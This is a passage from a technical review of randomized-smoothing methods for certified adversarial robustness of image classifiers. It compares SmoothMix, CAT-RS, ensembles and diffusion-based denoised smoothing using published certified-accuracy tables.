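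The paper's comparison with SmoothAdv overstates SmoothMix's advantage. It lists SmoothAdv at a single attack setting, with ACRs of 0.684 at $\sigma=0.5$ and 0.660 at $\sigma=1.0$. Jeong and Shin had earlier listed 0.717 and 0.785 for the best released SmoothAdv networks. Compared with those networks, SmoothMix leads by 0.020 at $\sigma=0.5$ and trails by 0.012 at $\sigma=1.0$.

On ImageNet, SmoothMix used one noise draw and one long attack step. At $\sigma=0.5$, its ACR was 0.846, compared with 0.825 for SmoothAdv and 0.733 for Gaussian training. Its certified accuracy at radius 0 was 55%, against 57% for Gaussian training, but at radius 1.5 it was nine points higher than Gaussian training. At $\sigma=1.0$, its ACR was 1.047. Compared with Gaussian training, its certified accuracy was four points lower at radius 0 and one point lower at 0.5, but one point higher at 1.0 and eight points higher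 at 3.0. At both noise levels, SmoothMix was within two points of SmoothAdv at every listed radius, and differences that small can't separate the methods on 500 images.

On MNIST at $\sigma=1.0$, more than half of SmoothMix's gain in ACR over Gaussian training did not need distant points. Gaussian training had an ACR of 1.620, while SmoothMix reached 1.723 when the search had to stay within a distance of 2 and 1.789 with no limit. Splitting a total distance of 8 into one, two, four or eight steps made little difference. Using one noise draw instead of four lowered the ACR from 1.789 to 1.744.

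### CAT-RS: separate losses for easy and hard images

In SmoothMix, an image's difficulty affects training only through the soft label. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, by Jeong and colleagues, proposes CAT-RS (confidence-aware training for randomized smoothing), which measures difficulty at each training step and changes the loss accordingly. CAT-RS runs $m=4$ noisy copies of an image through the network and estimates confidence as $\hat p$, the share the network labels correctly.

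An image can have low confidence because the network has not yet learned it, or because some noise draws hide what it shows. In the second case, fitting those draws means memorizing noise. CAT-RS therefore draws a random number $K$ from a binomial distribution with $m$ trials and success probability $\hat p$, and trains only on the $K$ copies with the lowest loss:

$$L^{\text{low}} = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{K} -\log F_y\big(x+\delta_{(i)}\big),$$

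where $\delta_{(1)},\dots,\delta_{(m)}$ are the noise vectors ordered from lowest loss to highest. On average this keeps the same share of copies as the network already gets right. At least one copy always stays in, since otherwise an image that the network always gets wrong would drop out of training altogether.

High-confidence images have the opposite problem. When the network is right on 99% of an image's noisy copies, four random draws contain no mistake 96% of the time, so Gaussian training rarely finds anything to correct. CAT-RS searches for harder noise near each draw and trains on the worst result:

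$$L^{\text{high}} = \max_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i^*-\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat y\,\|\,F(x+\delta_i^*)\big).$$

The search takes four gradient steps and moves each noise vector by at most $\epsilon=1.0$, which is small compared with the vector's length. It then rescales the noise to keep its original mean and standard deviation. The target $\hat y$ is a soft label from another network, which Jeong and colleagues trained beforehand with Gaussian noise at $\sigma=0.25$. The label gives the share of 10,000 noisy copies of the image that this network assigned to each class.

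SmoothAdv looks for one perturbation that works on all noisy copies together, while CAT-RS gives each copy its own. Like SmoothAdv with a single noise draw, it therefore trains against an attacker stronger than any real one, which can lower clean accuracy. CAT-RS tries to limit this cost by applying the worst-case loss only to images that seem easy:

$$L = L^{\text{low}} + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[K=m]\,L^{\text{high}}.$$

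The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 at the three usual noise levels on CIFAR-10. The condition $K=m$ is a soft threshold because the four votes and $K$ are random. An image's chance of getting the worst-case loss at a given step depends on its true vote share as follows.

| True vote share | 20% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the worst-case loss | 2% | 17% | 75% | 97% |

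### One image with four noise draws

Suppose the only classes are cat and dog, and $\lambda=1$. On four noisy copies of a cat image, the network gives cat probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.2.

1. Three of the four votes are correct, so $\hat p=0.75$.
2. The cross-entropies are 0.11, 0.36, 0.60 and 1.61. Gaussian training would use their average, 0.67.
3. CAT-RS draws $K$ from a binomial distribution with four trials and probability 0.75. The most likely value is 3.
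4. With $K=3$, the fourth copy drops out. The loss is $(0.11+0.36+0.60)/4=0.27$, and there is no worst-case term.
5. With $K=4$, all four copies stay in and the search begins. Suppose it lowers the cat probabilities to 0.75, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.05, and that the soft label is 90% cat and 10% dog. The divergences are 0.07, 0.45, 0.79 and 2.38. The largest counts, and the total loss is $0.67+2.38=3.04$ before rounding the parts.

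| $K$ | Probability | Copies used | Worst-case loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 5% | 1 | no | 0.03 |
| 2 | 21% | 2 | no | 0.12 |
| 3 | 42% | 3 | no | 0.27 |
| 4 | 32% | 4 | yes | 3.04 |

The loss on the same image varies widely from one step to the next. Averaged over $K$, the ordinary term is 0.35, about half its value under Gaussian training, while the worst-case term adds 0.75. If the network had been wrong on all four copies, CAT-RS would have trained only on the easiest one, at a quarter of its usual weight. This shifts training away from hard images, as Sun and colleagues later confirmed by measuring gradients.

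### Gains and losses at each radius

Gaussian training usually takes one noise draw per image and CAT-RS takes four, so part of CAT-RS's lead over Gaussian training could come from the extra draws. Sun and colleagues controlled for this on CIFAR-10 by giving Gaussian training four draws as well.

| $\sigma$ | Training | $r=0$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
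| 0.25 | Gaussian, four draws | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.486 |
| | SmoothMix | 77.1 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.543 |
| | CAT-RS | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 | Gaussian, four draws | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0 | 0.562 |
| | SmoothMix | 60.6 | 55.2 | 49.3 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 0 | 0.738 |
| | CAT-RS | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0 | 0.757 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian, four draws | 51.5 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 0.534 |
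| | SmoothMix | 42.4 | 39.4 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 23.9 | 18.6 | 0.788 |
| | CAT-RS | 43.2 | 40.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 | 0.815 |

Both methods lose 4 to 9 points of clean accuracy against this baseline. At $\sigma=0.25$ they are ahead of it from radius 0.25 on. At $\sigma=0.5$ and $\sigma=1.0$ they are still behind at radius 0.25 and ahead from radius 0.5 on, though at $\sigma=1.0$ the lead at radius 0.5 is less than a point. The gains grow to about 17 points at $\sigma=0.5$ and radius 1.5. At $\sigma=0.25$, SmoothMix's clean accuracy is half a point above that of one-draw Gaussian training but four points below the baseline's.

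CAT-RS has a higher ACR than SmoothMix at every noise level, by more than chance would explain. Over five training runs at $\sigma=0.5$, evaluated on 2,000 test images, Jeong and colleagues found an average ACR of 0.753 for CAT-RS and 0.736 for SmoothMix, with standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.006. They describe SmoothMix as the previous best at $\sigma=1.0$, but SmoothAdv has a higher ACR in their table, 0.790 compared with 0.773. CAT-RS therefore improves on the best earlier method at that noise level by 0.025, not 0.042.

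They tested only $\sigma=1.0$ on ImageNet, with two noise draws and one attack step to save time. With 1,000 classes, a network early in training classifies almost none of the noisy copies correctly, so they drew $K$ using the pre-trained network's confidence instead of the current network's.

| Training | $r=0$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
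| Gaussian | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 0.875 |
| SmoothAdv | 40 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 27 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 1.040 |
| SmoothMix | 40 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | 17 | 1.047 |
| CAT-RS | 44 | 38 | 35 | 31 | 27 | 24 | 20 | 17 | 1.071 |

On ImageNet, CAT-RS matches Gaussian training at the two smallest radii and beats it at all the others. It is the only method in the table that doesn't lose clean accuracy relative to Gaussian training. But the Gaussian baseline used only one noise draw per image. On CIFAR-10, using four draws instead of one raised the baseline's clean accuracy by three to five points, so the weaker baseline may partly explain why CAT-RS shows no loss on ImageNet.

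Another test used CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption such as fog and blur. At $\sigma=0.25$, CAT-RS classified 70.1% of them correctly, compared with 68.8% for MACER, 67.7% for SmoothMix and 64.4% for Gaussian training. Each combination of corruption and severity had only 100 images, so the lead over MACER may be due to chance.

### Which parts of CAT-RS matter

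Jeong and colleagues also removed parts of the loss one at a time, evaluating a smaller network (ResNet-20) at $\sigma=0.5$ on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Loss | $r=0$ | 1.0 | 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 66.2 | 21.3 | 7.9 | 0.523 |
| Easier copies only | 67.0 | 20.4 | 7.6 | 0.508 |
| Worst-case only | 55.2 | 34.8 | 26.5 | 0.685 |
| Gaussian plus worst-case | 62.4 | 34.4 | 22.5 | 0.694 |
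| Easier copies plus worst-case on every image | 59.7 | 35.5 | 23.6 | 0.706 |
| Full CAT-RS | 57.7 | 36.2 | 25.3 | 0.710 |

The worst-case loss provides nearly all of the gain. Adding it to plain Gaussian training raises the ACR from 0.523 to 0.694, while the two parts that treat images differently together add only 0.016. Restricting the worst-case loss to easy images accounts for 0.004 of that, which is too small a difference to trust from single runs.

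CAT-RS withholds the worst-case loss from hard images and drops their harder copies. Adding these two parts lowers clean accuracy from 62.4% to 57.7%, although they should protect it on hard images. A likely reason is that the classifier also learns from hard images through the soft labels in the worst-case loss, so without that loss and the harder copies, little remains to improve its accuracy on them. The experiment supports training on adversarial noise much more clearly than it supports sorting images by confidence.

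The details of the worst-case loss affect the ACR about as much as the sorting does. Averaging over the four draws instead of taking the worst lowers the ACR from 0.710 to 0.694. Replacing the soft label with the true label gives 0.701, and replacing it with the network's own average prediction gives 0.694.

Each method has a single main weight that trades clean accuracy for radius, so it is fairer to compare them at equal clean accuracy. On MNIST at $\sigma=1.0$, the published settings can be compared this way at about 94% clean accuracy.

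| Training | $r=0$ | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, $\lambda=10$ | 94.1 | 78.5 | 42.4 | 22.1 |
| SmoothMix, $\eta=4$ | 94.0 | 78.3 | 44.9 | 28.7 |
| CAT-RS, $\lambda=0.5$ | 94.1 | 78.9 | 46.2 | 28.1 |

CAT-RS and SmoothMix are both well ahead of consistency regularization at large radii, and they differ from each other by little more than a point. SmoothMix is less sensitive to its weight $\eta$ than CAT-RS is to its weight $\lambda$. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 16 lowers clean accuracy from 95.5% to 92.9%, while raising $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 4 lowers it from 94.9% to 87.2%.

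### Training cost

Training a CIFAR-10 network on one NVIDIA TITAN X card took 8.7 hours with consistency regularization, 12.5 hours with SmoothMix and two noise draws, 33.3 hours with SmoothMix and four, and 25.3 hours with CAT-RS. At $\sigma=0.25$ the extra training time raises the ACR only slightly, from 0.552 with consistency regularization to 0.553 with SmoothMix and two draws and 0.562 with CAT-RS.

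The figure for CAT-RS seems to leave out the time needed to compute the soft labels, which requires running a trained network on 10,000 noisy copies of each of the 50,000 training images. At the speed Cohen and colleagues measured for certification, this would take about 21 hours on an RTX 2080 Ti, nearly as long as the training. The same labels can be used for every noise level, so the extra time matters less to someone who trains several networks.

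## 2020 to 2026: ensembles as base classifiers

An ensemble combines several networks trained with an existing method, whereas the methods described so far change how a single network learns. For each noisy copy of an image, the ensemble averages the networks' outputs and returns the class with the highest average. The radius theorem holds for any function that returns a class, so the usual certification procedure applies to an ensemble unchanged.

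*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2020) introduced SWEEN, the first method to combine ensembles with smoothing. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) explained why averaging raises $p_A$ and measured the increase.

### Why averaging steadies the votes

Take one image, and let a network's margin be the raw score of the true class minus that of the strongest other class. The network votes for the true class whenever its margin is positive. Under noise, the margin varies around some mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $s$. Suppose that $k$ networks have margins $z_1,\dots,z_k$ with this same mean and standard deviation, and that any two of them have correlation $c$. The average margin still has mean $\mu$, but its variance is

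$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1k\sum_{l=1}^{k} z_l\Big)=\frac{1}{k^2}\Big(k\,s^2+k(k-1)\,c\,s^2\Big)=s^2\;\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}.$$

The first term in the large bracket comes from the $k$ individual variances and the second from the $k(k-1)$ covariances. As the number of networks grows, the variance approaches $c\,s^2$, so averaging does not reduce the variance if all the networks respond to noise in the same way ($c=1$).

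If the margin is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, then $p_A=\Phi(\mu/s)$ and the certified radius is $\sigma\mu/s$. One network with $\mu=s$ has $p_A=0.841$ and a radius of $1.0\sigma$. An ensemble of ten such networks with $c=0.5$ has 0.55 times the variance and 0.74 times the standard deviation, which raises $p_A$ to 0.911 and the radius to about $1.35\sigma$. At this correlation, adding more networks cannot raise the radius above $1.41\sigma$.

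Averaging pushes the vote share further from one half, whether it starts above or below. If the mean margin is $-0.25s$, averaging the same ten networks lowers the true class's share from 40% to 37%. With two classes this does no harm, because the image was already misclassified.

Suppose that each network gives the true class a probability of 1.0 on 60% of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest. If the networks' mistakes are independent, averaging many of them gives the true class about 0.6 on every copy, and so nearly all the votes. Its average probability over the copies is still 0.6. SWEEN's theory includes the general result that averaging over the noise and averaging over networks can be done in either order. On any one image, an ensemble's soft smoothed classifier therefore gives the true class no more probability than its best member's does, and the benefit appears only when the ensemble's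 predictions on the noisy copies are counted as votes.

### How well the model fits real networks

Horváth and colleagues split each network's output into a clean part, which varies between training runs, and a noise part, which varies between noisy copies of an input. They assume these parts are independent, the noise part averages zero, and the covariance between two networks has the same structure as the covariance within one but is smaller. The variance formula then applies to each part separately.

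The predicted vote share includes variation in both the clean part, which differs between training runs, and the noise part, so it is an average over possible training runs. Once the networks are trained, the clean part is fixed and the votes vary only because of the noise part. Averaging the clean part across networks protects against an unlucky training run, but how much steadier the votes become depends on the correlation between the networks' responses to noise.

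They checked the assumptions on 50 ResNet-20 networks that differed only in their random seeds, using 100 images with 1,000 noise draws each. The fit was excellent at $\sigma=0.25$. At $\sigma=1.0$, the noise part of the output, measured from the output on the clean image, no longer averaged to zero because the networks were not close to linear over such large distances. Measuring it from the mean output under noise restored the fit. This also seems the better definition, since the network receives only noisy images during smoothing.

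Without the normal distribution, Horváth and colleagues have only a bound from Chebyshev's inequality, which for two classes is one minus the ratio of the variance to the squared mean margin. In the example above, this guarantees a vote share of 0 for one network and 0.45 for ten, neither of which is enough to certify anything.

### Gains by training method

On CIFAR-10 they compared single ResNet-110 networks with ensembles of ten, using every twentieth test image (500 in all). The single network in each comparison was the best of the ten on a separate set of images.

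| $\sigma$ | Training | ACR, one network | ACR, ten networks | Gain in ACR | Clean accuracy, one / ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 0.450 | 0.541 | 20% | 77.6 / 83.4 |
| | Consistency | 0.546 | 0.583 | 7% | 75.6 / 76.8 |
| | SmoothAdv | 0.527 | 0.560 | 6% | 70.4 / 71.6 |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% | 65.8 / 69.0 |
| | Consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 7% | 63.2 / 65.0 |
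| | SmoothAdv | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% | 52.6 / 52.4 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian | 0.532 | 0.607 | 14% | 48.0 / 49.4 |
| | Consistency | 0.778 | 0.809 | 4% | 45.4 / 46.4 |
| | SmoothAdv | 0.844 | 0.855 | 1% | 45.4 / 44.8 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 5% to 21%, but three of these nine are below 5%. The gains are largest for Gaussian training, probably because consistency regularization and SmoothAdv already remove much of the variation that averaging would. At $\sigma=0.5$, switching a single network from Gaussian training to consistency regularization raises ACR more than ensembling it with nine other Gaussian-trained networks.

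Ensembles rarely lose clean accuracy to gain certified radius, unlike most of the better training losses. For Gaussian training at $\sigma=0.5$, ensembling raised certified accuracy at every radius, from 65.8% to 69.0% at radius 0 and from 22.0% to 29.8% at radius 1.0.

The ACRs in this table should be compared cautiously with those from other papers. At $\sigma=1.0$, the released MACER network scores 0.797 on these 500 images but scored 0.744 when Jeong and Shin tested it on all 10,000. The 0.855 for ten SmoothAdv networks, the highest ACR published at the time, is probably also partly due to the choice of images.

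On ImageNet, ensembles of three ResNet-50 networks at $\sigma=1.0$ improved on their best member's ACR by 13% with Gaussian training (0.856 to 0.968), 8% with consistency regularization (1.022 to 1.108) and 5% with SmoothAdv (1.011 to 1.065). A single CAT-RS network later reached 1.071, above the SmoothAdv ensemble but below the consistency-regularized one.

### How many networks

Most of the gain comes from the first few networks. The table gives ACRs for ResNet-20 ensembles on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.25$, next to the radius from the worked example with $c=0.5$.

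| Networks | Radius in the example | Gaussian | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00\sigma$ | 0.434 | 0.528 |
| 3 | $1.22\sigma$ | 0.486 | 0.544 |
| 5 | $1.29\sigma$ | 0.500 | 0.547 |
| 10 | $1.35\sigma$ | 0.510 | 0.547 |
| 50 | $1.40\sigma$ | 0.517 | 0.551 |

With Gaussian training, three networks give 63% of the improvement that 50 networks give, and ten give 92%. The example predicts 56% and 87%, which is close for such a simple model.

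The gains from ensembling are too large to be due to chance. Horváth and colleagues grouped 50 Gaussian-trained networks into ten ensembles of five, which raised the mean ACR from 0.435 to 0.499. The standard deviation of ACR was 0.005 across single networks and 0.0025 across ensembles.

Several small networks can be a better use of computation than one large one. An ensemble of five ResNet-20s takes about as long to certify as one ResNet-110, and only slightly longer to train. With Gaussian training, the ensemble had ACRs of 0.500, 0.615 and 0.590 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.450, 0.535 and 0.532 for the ResNet-110. With consistency regularization, the ensemble's ACR was 0.015 higher at $\sigma=0.5$ and the same at the other two levels.

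### The cost of certification, and two ways to reduce it

An ensemble of $k$ networks takes $k$ times as much computation to train and certify as a single network. Certifying the 500 CIFAR-10 images took 4.1 hours for one ResNet-110 and 41 hours for ten. On ImageNet, three ResNet-50s took 26 hours on two graphics cards. Training can take longer than certification. One SmoothAdv network took 103 hours to train at $\sigma=0.25$, so ten would take 43 days on one card.

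Using the same computation to classify more noisy copies with a single network helps less than using an ensemble. With a million copies instead of 100,000, the ACR of a Gaussian-trained network at $\sigma=0.5$ rose from 0.535 to 0.552, far below the ensemble's 0.648. For a network trained with consistency regularization, it rose from 0.708 to 0.752, almost equal to the ensemble's 0.756. But nearly all of this gain came from raising the largest radius that sampling can certify, which allowed 14.6% of images to be certified at radius 2.0. Certified accuracy barely changed at radii up to 1.75.

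Horváth and colleagues reduce the number of noisy copies with adaptive sampling, which works when the user has a target radius $r$ and only needs to know whether the prediction can be certified at that radius.

1. Guess the winning class from 100 noisy copies, as usual.
2. Draw 100 fresh copies and compute both a lower and an upper confidence bound on $p_A$. Certify if the lower bound reaches $\Phi(r/\sigma)$, and give up if the upper bound falls short of it.
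3. If neither happens, repeat with 1,000 fresh copies, then 10,000, then 120,000.

The procedure could issue a wrong certificate at any of its four stages, so each stage gets a quarter of the allowed error of 0.001. The last stage uses 120,000 copies instead of 100,000 to make up for this stricter limit. At $\sigma=0.25$, a target radius of 0.25 requires 84.1% of the vote. If the first 100 copies all agree, the lower bound is 92.0%, so certification stops there. A target radius of 0.75 requires 99.87%, and 1,000 unanimous votes give a lower bound of only 99.2%, so no image can pass before the third stage.

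The second technique, K-consensus, runs the networks in order of their accuracy on held-out noisy images. If the first $K$ agree on a class, the ensemble returns it without running the others. The ensemble is still a fixed function of the noisy image, so the guarantee holds. For ten networks trained with consistency regularization at $\sigma=0.25$, $K=5$ kept the full ACR of 0.583 and made certification 1.6 times faster. With $K=2$, certification was 3.3 times faster and the ACR was 0.576.

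Together, the two techniques cut the 41 hours to 37 minutes at a target radius of 0.25 and to 4.1 hours at 0.75. Horváth and colleagues point out that an ensemble certified this way can be faster than a single network certified in the standard way, but adaptive sampling speeds up the single network too. With the speedups they measured, the single network would take about 7 minutes at 0.25 and 46 minutes at 0.75, so an ensemble of ten would still take about five times as long.

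### Does it help to weight the networks?

SWEEN chooses the weights by minimizing a loss on the training set, so that poor networks count for less. Horváth and colleagues compared weights learned on held-out images with a plain average of ten networks at $\sigma=0.25$. The weighted ensembles had slightly lower ACRs, 0.538 against 0.541 with Gaussian training and 0.579 against 0.583 with consistency regularization. Giving each network a single vote lowered the ACRs further, to 0.529 and 0.574, because it discards the size of each margin.

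This result is expected for networks that differ only in their random seeds, since there is no reason to weight one more than another. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) reports the same for RobBoost, a method for weighting models in certification without noise. For five models with the same architecture, the best weights were each close to one fifth.

Horváth and colleagues did not compare their results with SWEEN's published figures. They say that SWEEN's evaluation does not account for the confidence level of its sampling or correct for multiple tests, so it measures average robustness over the data instead of certifying individual images. This flaw does not affect weighted averaging itself, because an ensemble with fixed weights is still an ordinary base classifier and can be certified in the standard way.

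Weights have more to offer when the networks come from different training methods, which is the case that Liu and colleagues designed EsbRS for. It needs no training beyond that of its members. With equal weights, they bound the variance of the ensemble's margin by

$$\beta+\frac{\alpha-\beta}{k},$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest variance of any member's margin and $\beta$ the largest covariance between two members. They warn that an ensemble may do worse than its members if $\beta$ is not smaller than $\alpha$. From the same analysis they derive weights that depend on the input. The ensemble must compute these weights again for every noisy copy, as the paper's definition implies. If it computed them once from the original image, an attacker's perturbation could change the weights too, and the theorem would not cover that. Routing each input to one of several models raises the same problem.

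Liu and colleagues report radii up to 8% larger than SmoothAdv's and 15% larger than MACER's. But they obtained these gains with ensembles that included networks trained with AdvMacer, their own combination of the two methods, so the figures do not isolate the effect of ensembling.

### Does it help to make the networks differ?

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) state in the abstract of *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* that standard ensembles achieve "only marginal improvement" over a single model. They prove that an ensemble of sufficiently smooth models is certifiably robust if and only if its members have diverse gradients and a large confidence margin. Their diversity-regularized training (DRT) adds terms to the loss that encourage both.

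These two conditions correspond closely to the quantities in the variance argument. If a network is roughly linear over the range of the noise, its margin changes by the dot product of its gradient with the noise, and the correlation $c$ between two such networks is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. For example, a correlation of 0.5 means the gradients are 60° apart. More diverse gradients therefore lower $c$, and a large confidence margin raises $\mu$.

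The formula also gives the potential benefit of diversity. Three networks with $c=0.5$ raise the radius in the worked example to $1.22\sigma$. If training lowered $c$ to 0.3, three networks would reach $1.37\sigma$, slightly more than ten networks do at $c=0.5$. But a drop of about 11% in the mean margin would cancel the gain from lowering $c$, so diversity helps only if the individual networks stay nearly as good.

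Results for networks from different training methods fit this. At $\sigma=0.25$, Horváth and colleagues combined a SmoothAdv network (ACR 0.542) with one trained for consistency (ACR 0.546), and the ensemble's ACR was 0.572. Adding a MACER network, which has a lower certified accuracy at large radii, reduced the ACR to 0.567. They conclude that mixing methods helps much less than combining similar networks, but their comparison is with ensembles of ten similar networks. The 5% gain from two networks is larger than the 3% that three ResNet-20s gained when all used consistency regularization. On ImageNet, the three SmoothAdv networks had different attack radii and uneven clean accuracies of 40.6%, 39.4% and 32.0%. Their ensemble had a clean accuracy of 38.6%, lower than two of its members.

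The claim that ordinary ensembles bring only a marginal improvement holds for members that are already robust, such as SmoothAdv networks at $\sigma=1.0$, but not for Gaussian-trained members, where different random seeds alone provide enough diversity for the 20% gains in the table above. Yang and colleagues report that DRT ensembles beat existing single models and ensembles on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

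According to *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), DRT also doubles the number of training epochs on CIFAR-10, because it takes networks that have completed their full 150 epochs and fine-tunes them for another 150. It needs more memory too, since the diversity term contains gradients with respect to the input image. Isolating the effect of diversity would require training a plain ensemble for the same 150 extra epochs. Without such a comparison, averaging a few networks trained with different seeds is the simpler choice, and its benefit is well measured.

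### Cheaper sources of members

The multi-head paper proposes training one network with several heads and averaging their outputs. It compares this with ensembles of five separate networks and finds that both improve ACR over single networks trained with Gaussian noise, consistency regularization or SmoothMix. Heads that share most of their layers probably respond to noise more similarly than separate networks do, which would limit the gain, but they avoid most of the extra computation.

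Horváth and colleagues put four different denoisers, networks that remove noise from an image, in front of one ResNet-110 trained on clean images, and averaged the ResNet's four outputs. At $\sigma=0.25$, the ACR rose from 0.378 with the best single denoiser to 0.445 with all four, although clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 75.2%. The method requires no new classifier training, but each noisy copy of an image must go through the ResNet four times, once for each denoiser.

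Adding random noise to a network's weights takes even less compute, since it produces any number of slightly different networks from one. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) studies a classifier that draws Gaussian noise for both the weights and the image, and returns the class that wins most often over both. Each vote comes from a single perturbed network, so the overall vote share is just the average of the individual networks' shares, and the classifier lacks the benefit described above. Ten networks that each have $p_A=0.841$ would still have 0.841 if they voted one at a time. To gain the benefit of an ensemble, the outputs have to be averaged before each vote, as the name of Yang and colleagues' strategy, "Ensemble-before-Smoothing", indicates.

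Jin and colleagues also bound the expected error over the whole data distribution, for perturbations within a certain radius, in terms of the error on the training set. The bound holds with high probability over the choice of training data and gives no certificate for a particular image, so their radius cannot be compared with $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The bound requires that, at least half the time, the noise on weights and images changes the output by less than an eighth of the chosen margin for every possible input. That condition seems unrealistic at the usual noise levels.

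Both the bound and the radius depend on each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. Jin and colleagues therefore train with a regularizer that reduces this norm by penalizing correlations between the layer's outputs under Gaussian noise. It adds little training time, and they report better certified robustness. The regularizer could be used on the members of any ensemble.

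### CEAR and the problem of baselines

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, combine several sources of diversity. Each ensemble has five networks, which learn from the softened predictions of teacher networks. Each network also trains at its own noise level, drawn at random from within 50% of the smoothing noise. For voting, they test an average weighted by each network's certified accuracy and the geometric median, which limits the influence of outlying predictions.

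The certificate applies Cohen and colleagues' theorem to the whole ensemble and is sound in principle. However, at $\sigma=0.5$ the weighted version reportedly certifies 5% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2.0, while 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 1.9. Either that entry is a mistake or certification used more copies. The paper's formulas also use the same images to set the weights and measure certified accuracy, although with only five weights this should inflate the results very little.

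The baselines are a bigger problem. Sadig and colleagues compare CEAR only with SWEEN and a single Gaussian-trained network, which does much worse than the original from 2019. The entries below are certified accuracies, in percent, on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=1.0$.

| Base classifier | $r=0$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, Sadig and colleagues | 42 | 23 | 11 | 6 |
| SWEEN, Sadig and colleagues | 43 | 26 | 16 | 9 |
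| CEAR, weighted | 47 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| One network, Cohen and colleagues | 47 | 34 | 22 | 14 |
| Five ResNet-20s, Horváth and colleagues | 49 | 38 | 24 | 16 |

CEAR's ensemble of five ResNet-110 networks performs about as well as the single ResNet-110 from 2019 and slightly worse than a plain average of five much smaller networks. At $\sigma=0.5$, the best CEAR variant certifies 25% of images at radius 1.0, while a single network trained with consistency regularization certifies 36%.

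The experiments are also inconclusive on whether varying the training noise level helps. At $\sigma=1.0$ and radius 1.0, varying it raised certified accuracy from 15% to 20% with the weighted average and from 16% to 18% with the geometric median. At $\sigma=0.5$, it changed certified accuracy by one point with the weighted average and lowered it from 25% to 17% with the geometric median.

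## 2022 to 2025: pretrained models and fine-tuning under noise

Nearly all the methods described so far teach a network to classify noisy images. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead removes the noise first and gives the result to a classifier trained on clean images. Using a denoiser they trained for the purpose, it certified 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for Gaussian training. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model and reached 71% without training anything.

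### Denoise, then classify

A diffusion model generates images by reversing a process that gradually adds Gaussian noise to them. It is trained on images at many noise levels and learns to predict the noise in each image, given its level. Its input has the form $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and the timestep $t$ sets the noise level. To classify a noisy copy $x+\delta$, Carlini and colleagues find the timestep at which $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t=\sigma^2$ and multiply the copy by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. They then run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image, and pass the estimate to the classifier. The diffusion model and the classifier together map a noisy image to a class, so they form one base classifier and the usual certificate applies. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds its base classifiers in the same way.

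For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT-large, a 305-million-parameter classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean images.

| Base classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| SmoothAdv | 56 | 45 | 38 | 28 | 20 |
| Plain ensemble of three | 57.0 | 44.6 | 38.4 | 28.6 | 21.2 |
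| DRT ensemble | 46.8 | 44.4 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Diffusion model and BEiT | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The paper claims the best results up to radius 2.0, but in its own table the DRT ensemble is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. Denoising leads clearly at 0.5 and 1.0, where its clean accuracy is also much higher. The best denoising system at radius 1.0 has 77% clean accuracy, compared with 55% for SmoothAdv.

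Carlini and colleagues attribute the poor result at radius 3.0 to the diffusion model "hallucinating" content from other classes under heavy noise. They also certified ImageNet images with 10,000 noisy copies instead of the usual 100,000, which probably contributed. At $\sigma=1.0$, a radius of 3.0 requires 99.87% of the vote. An image can lose about 100 votes and still pass with 100,000 copies, but only three with 10,000. An image with a true loss rate of 0.08% would therefore nearly always pass with 100,000 copies and nearly always fail with 10,000.

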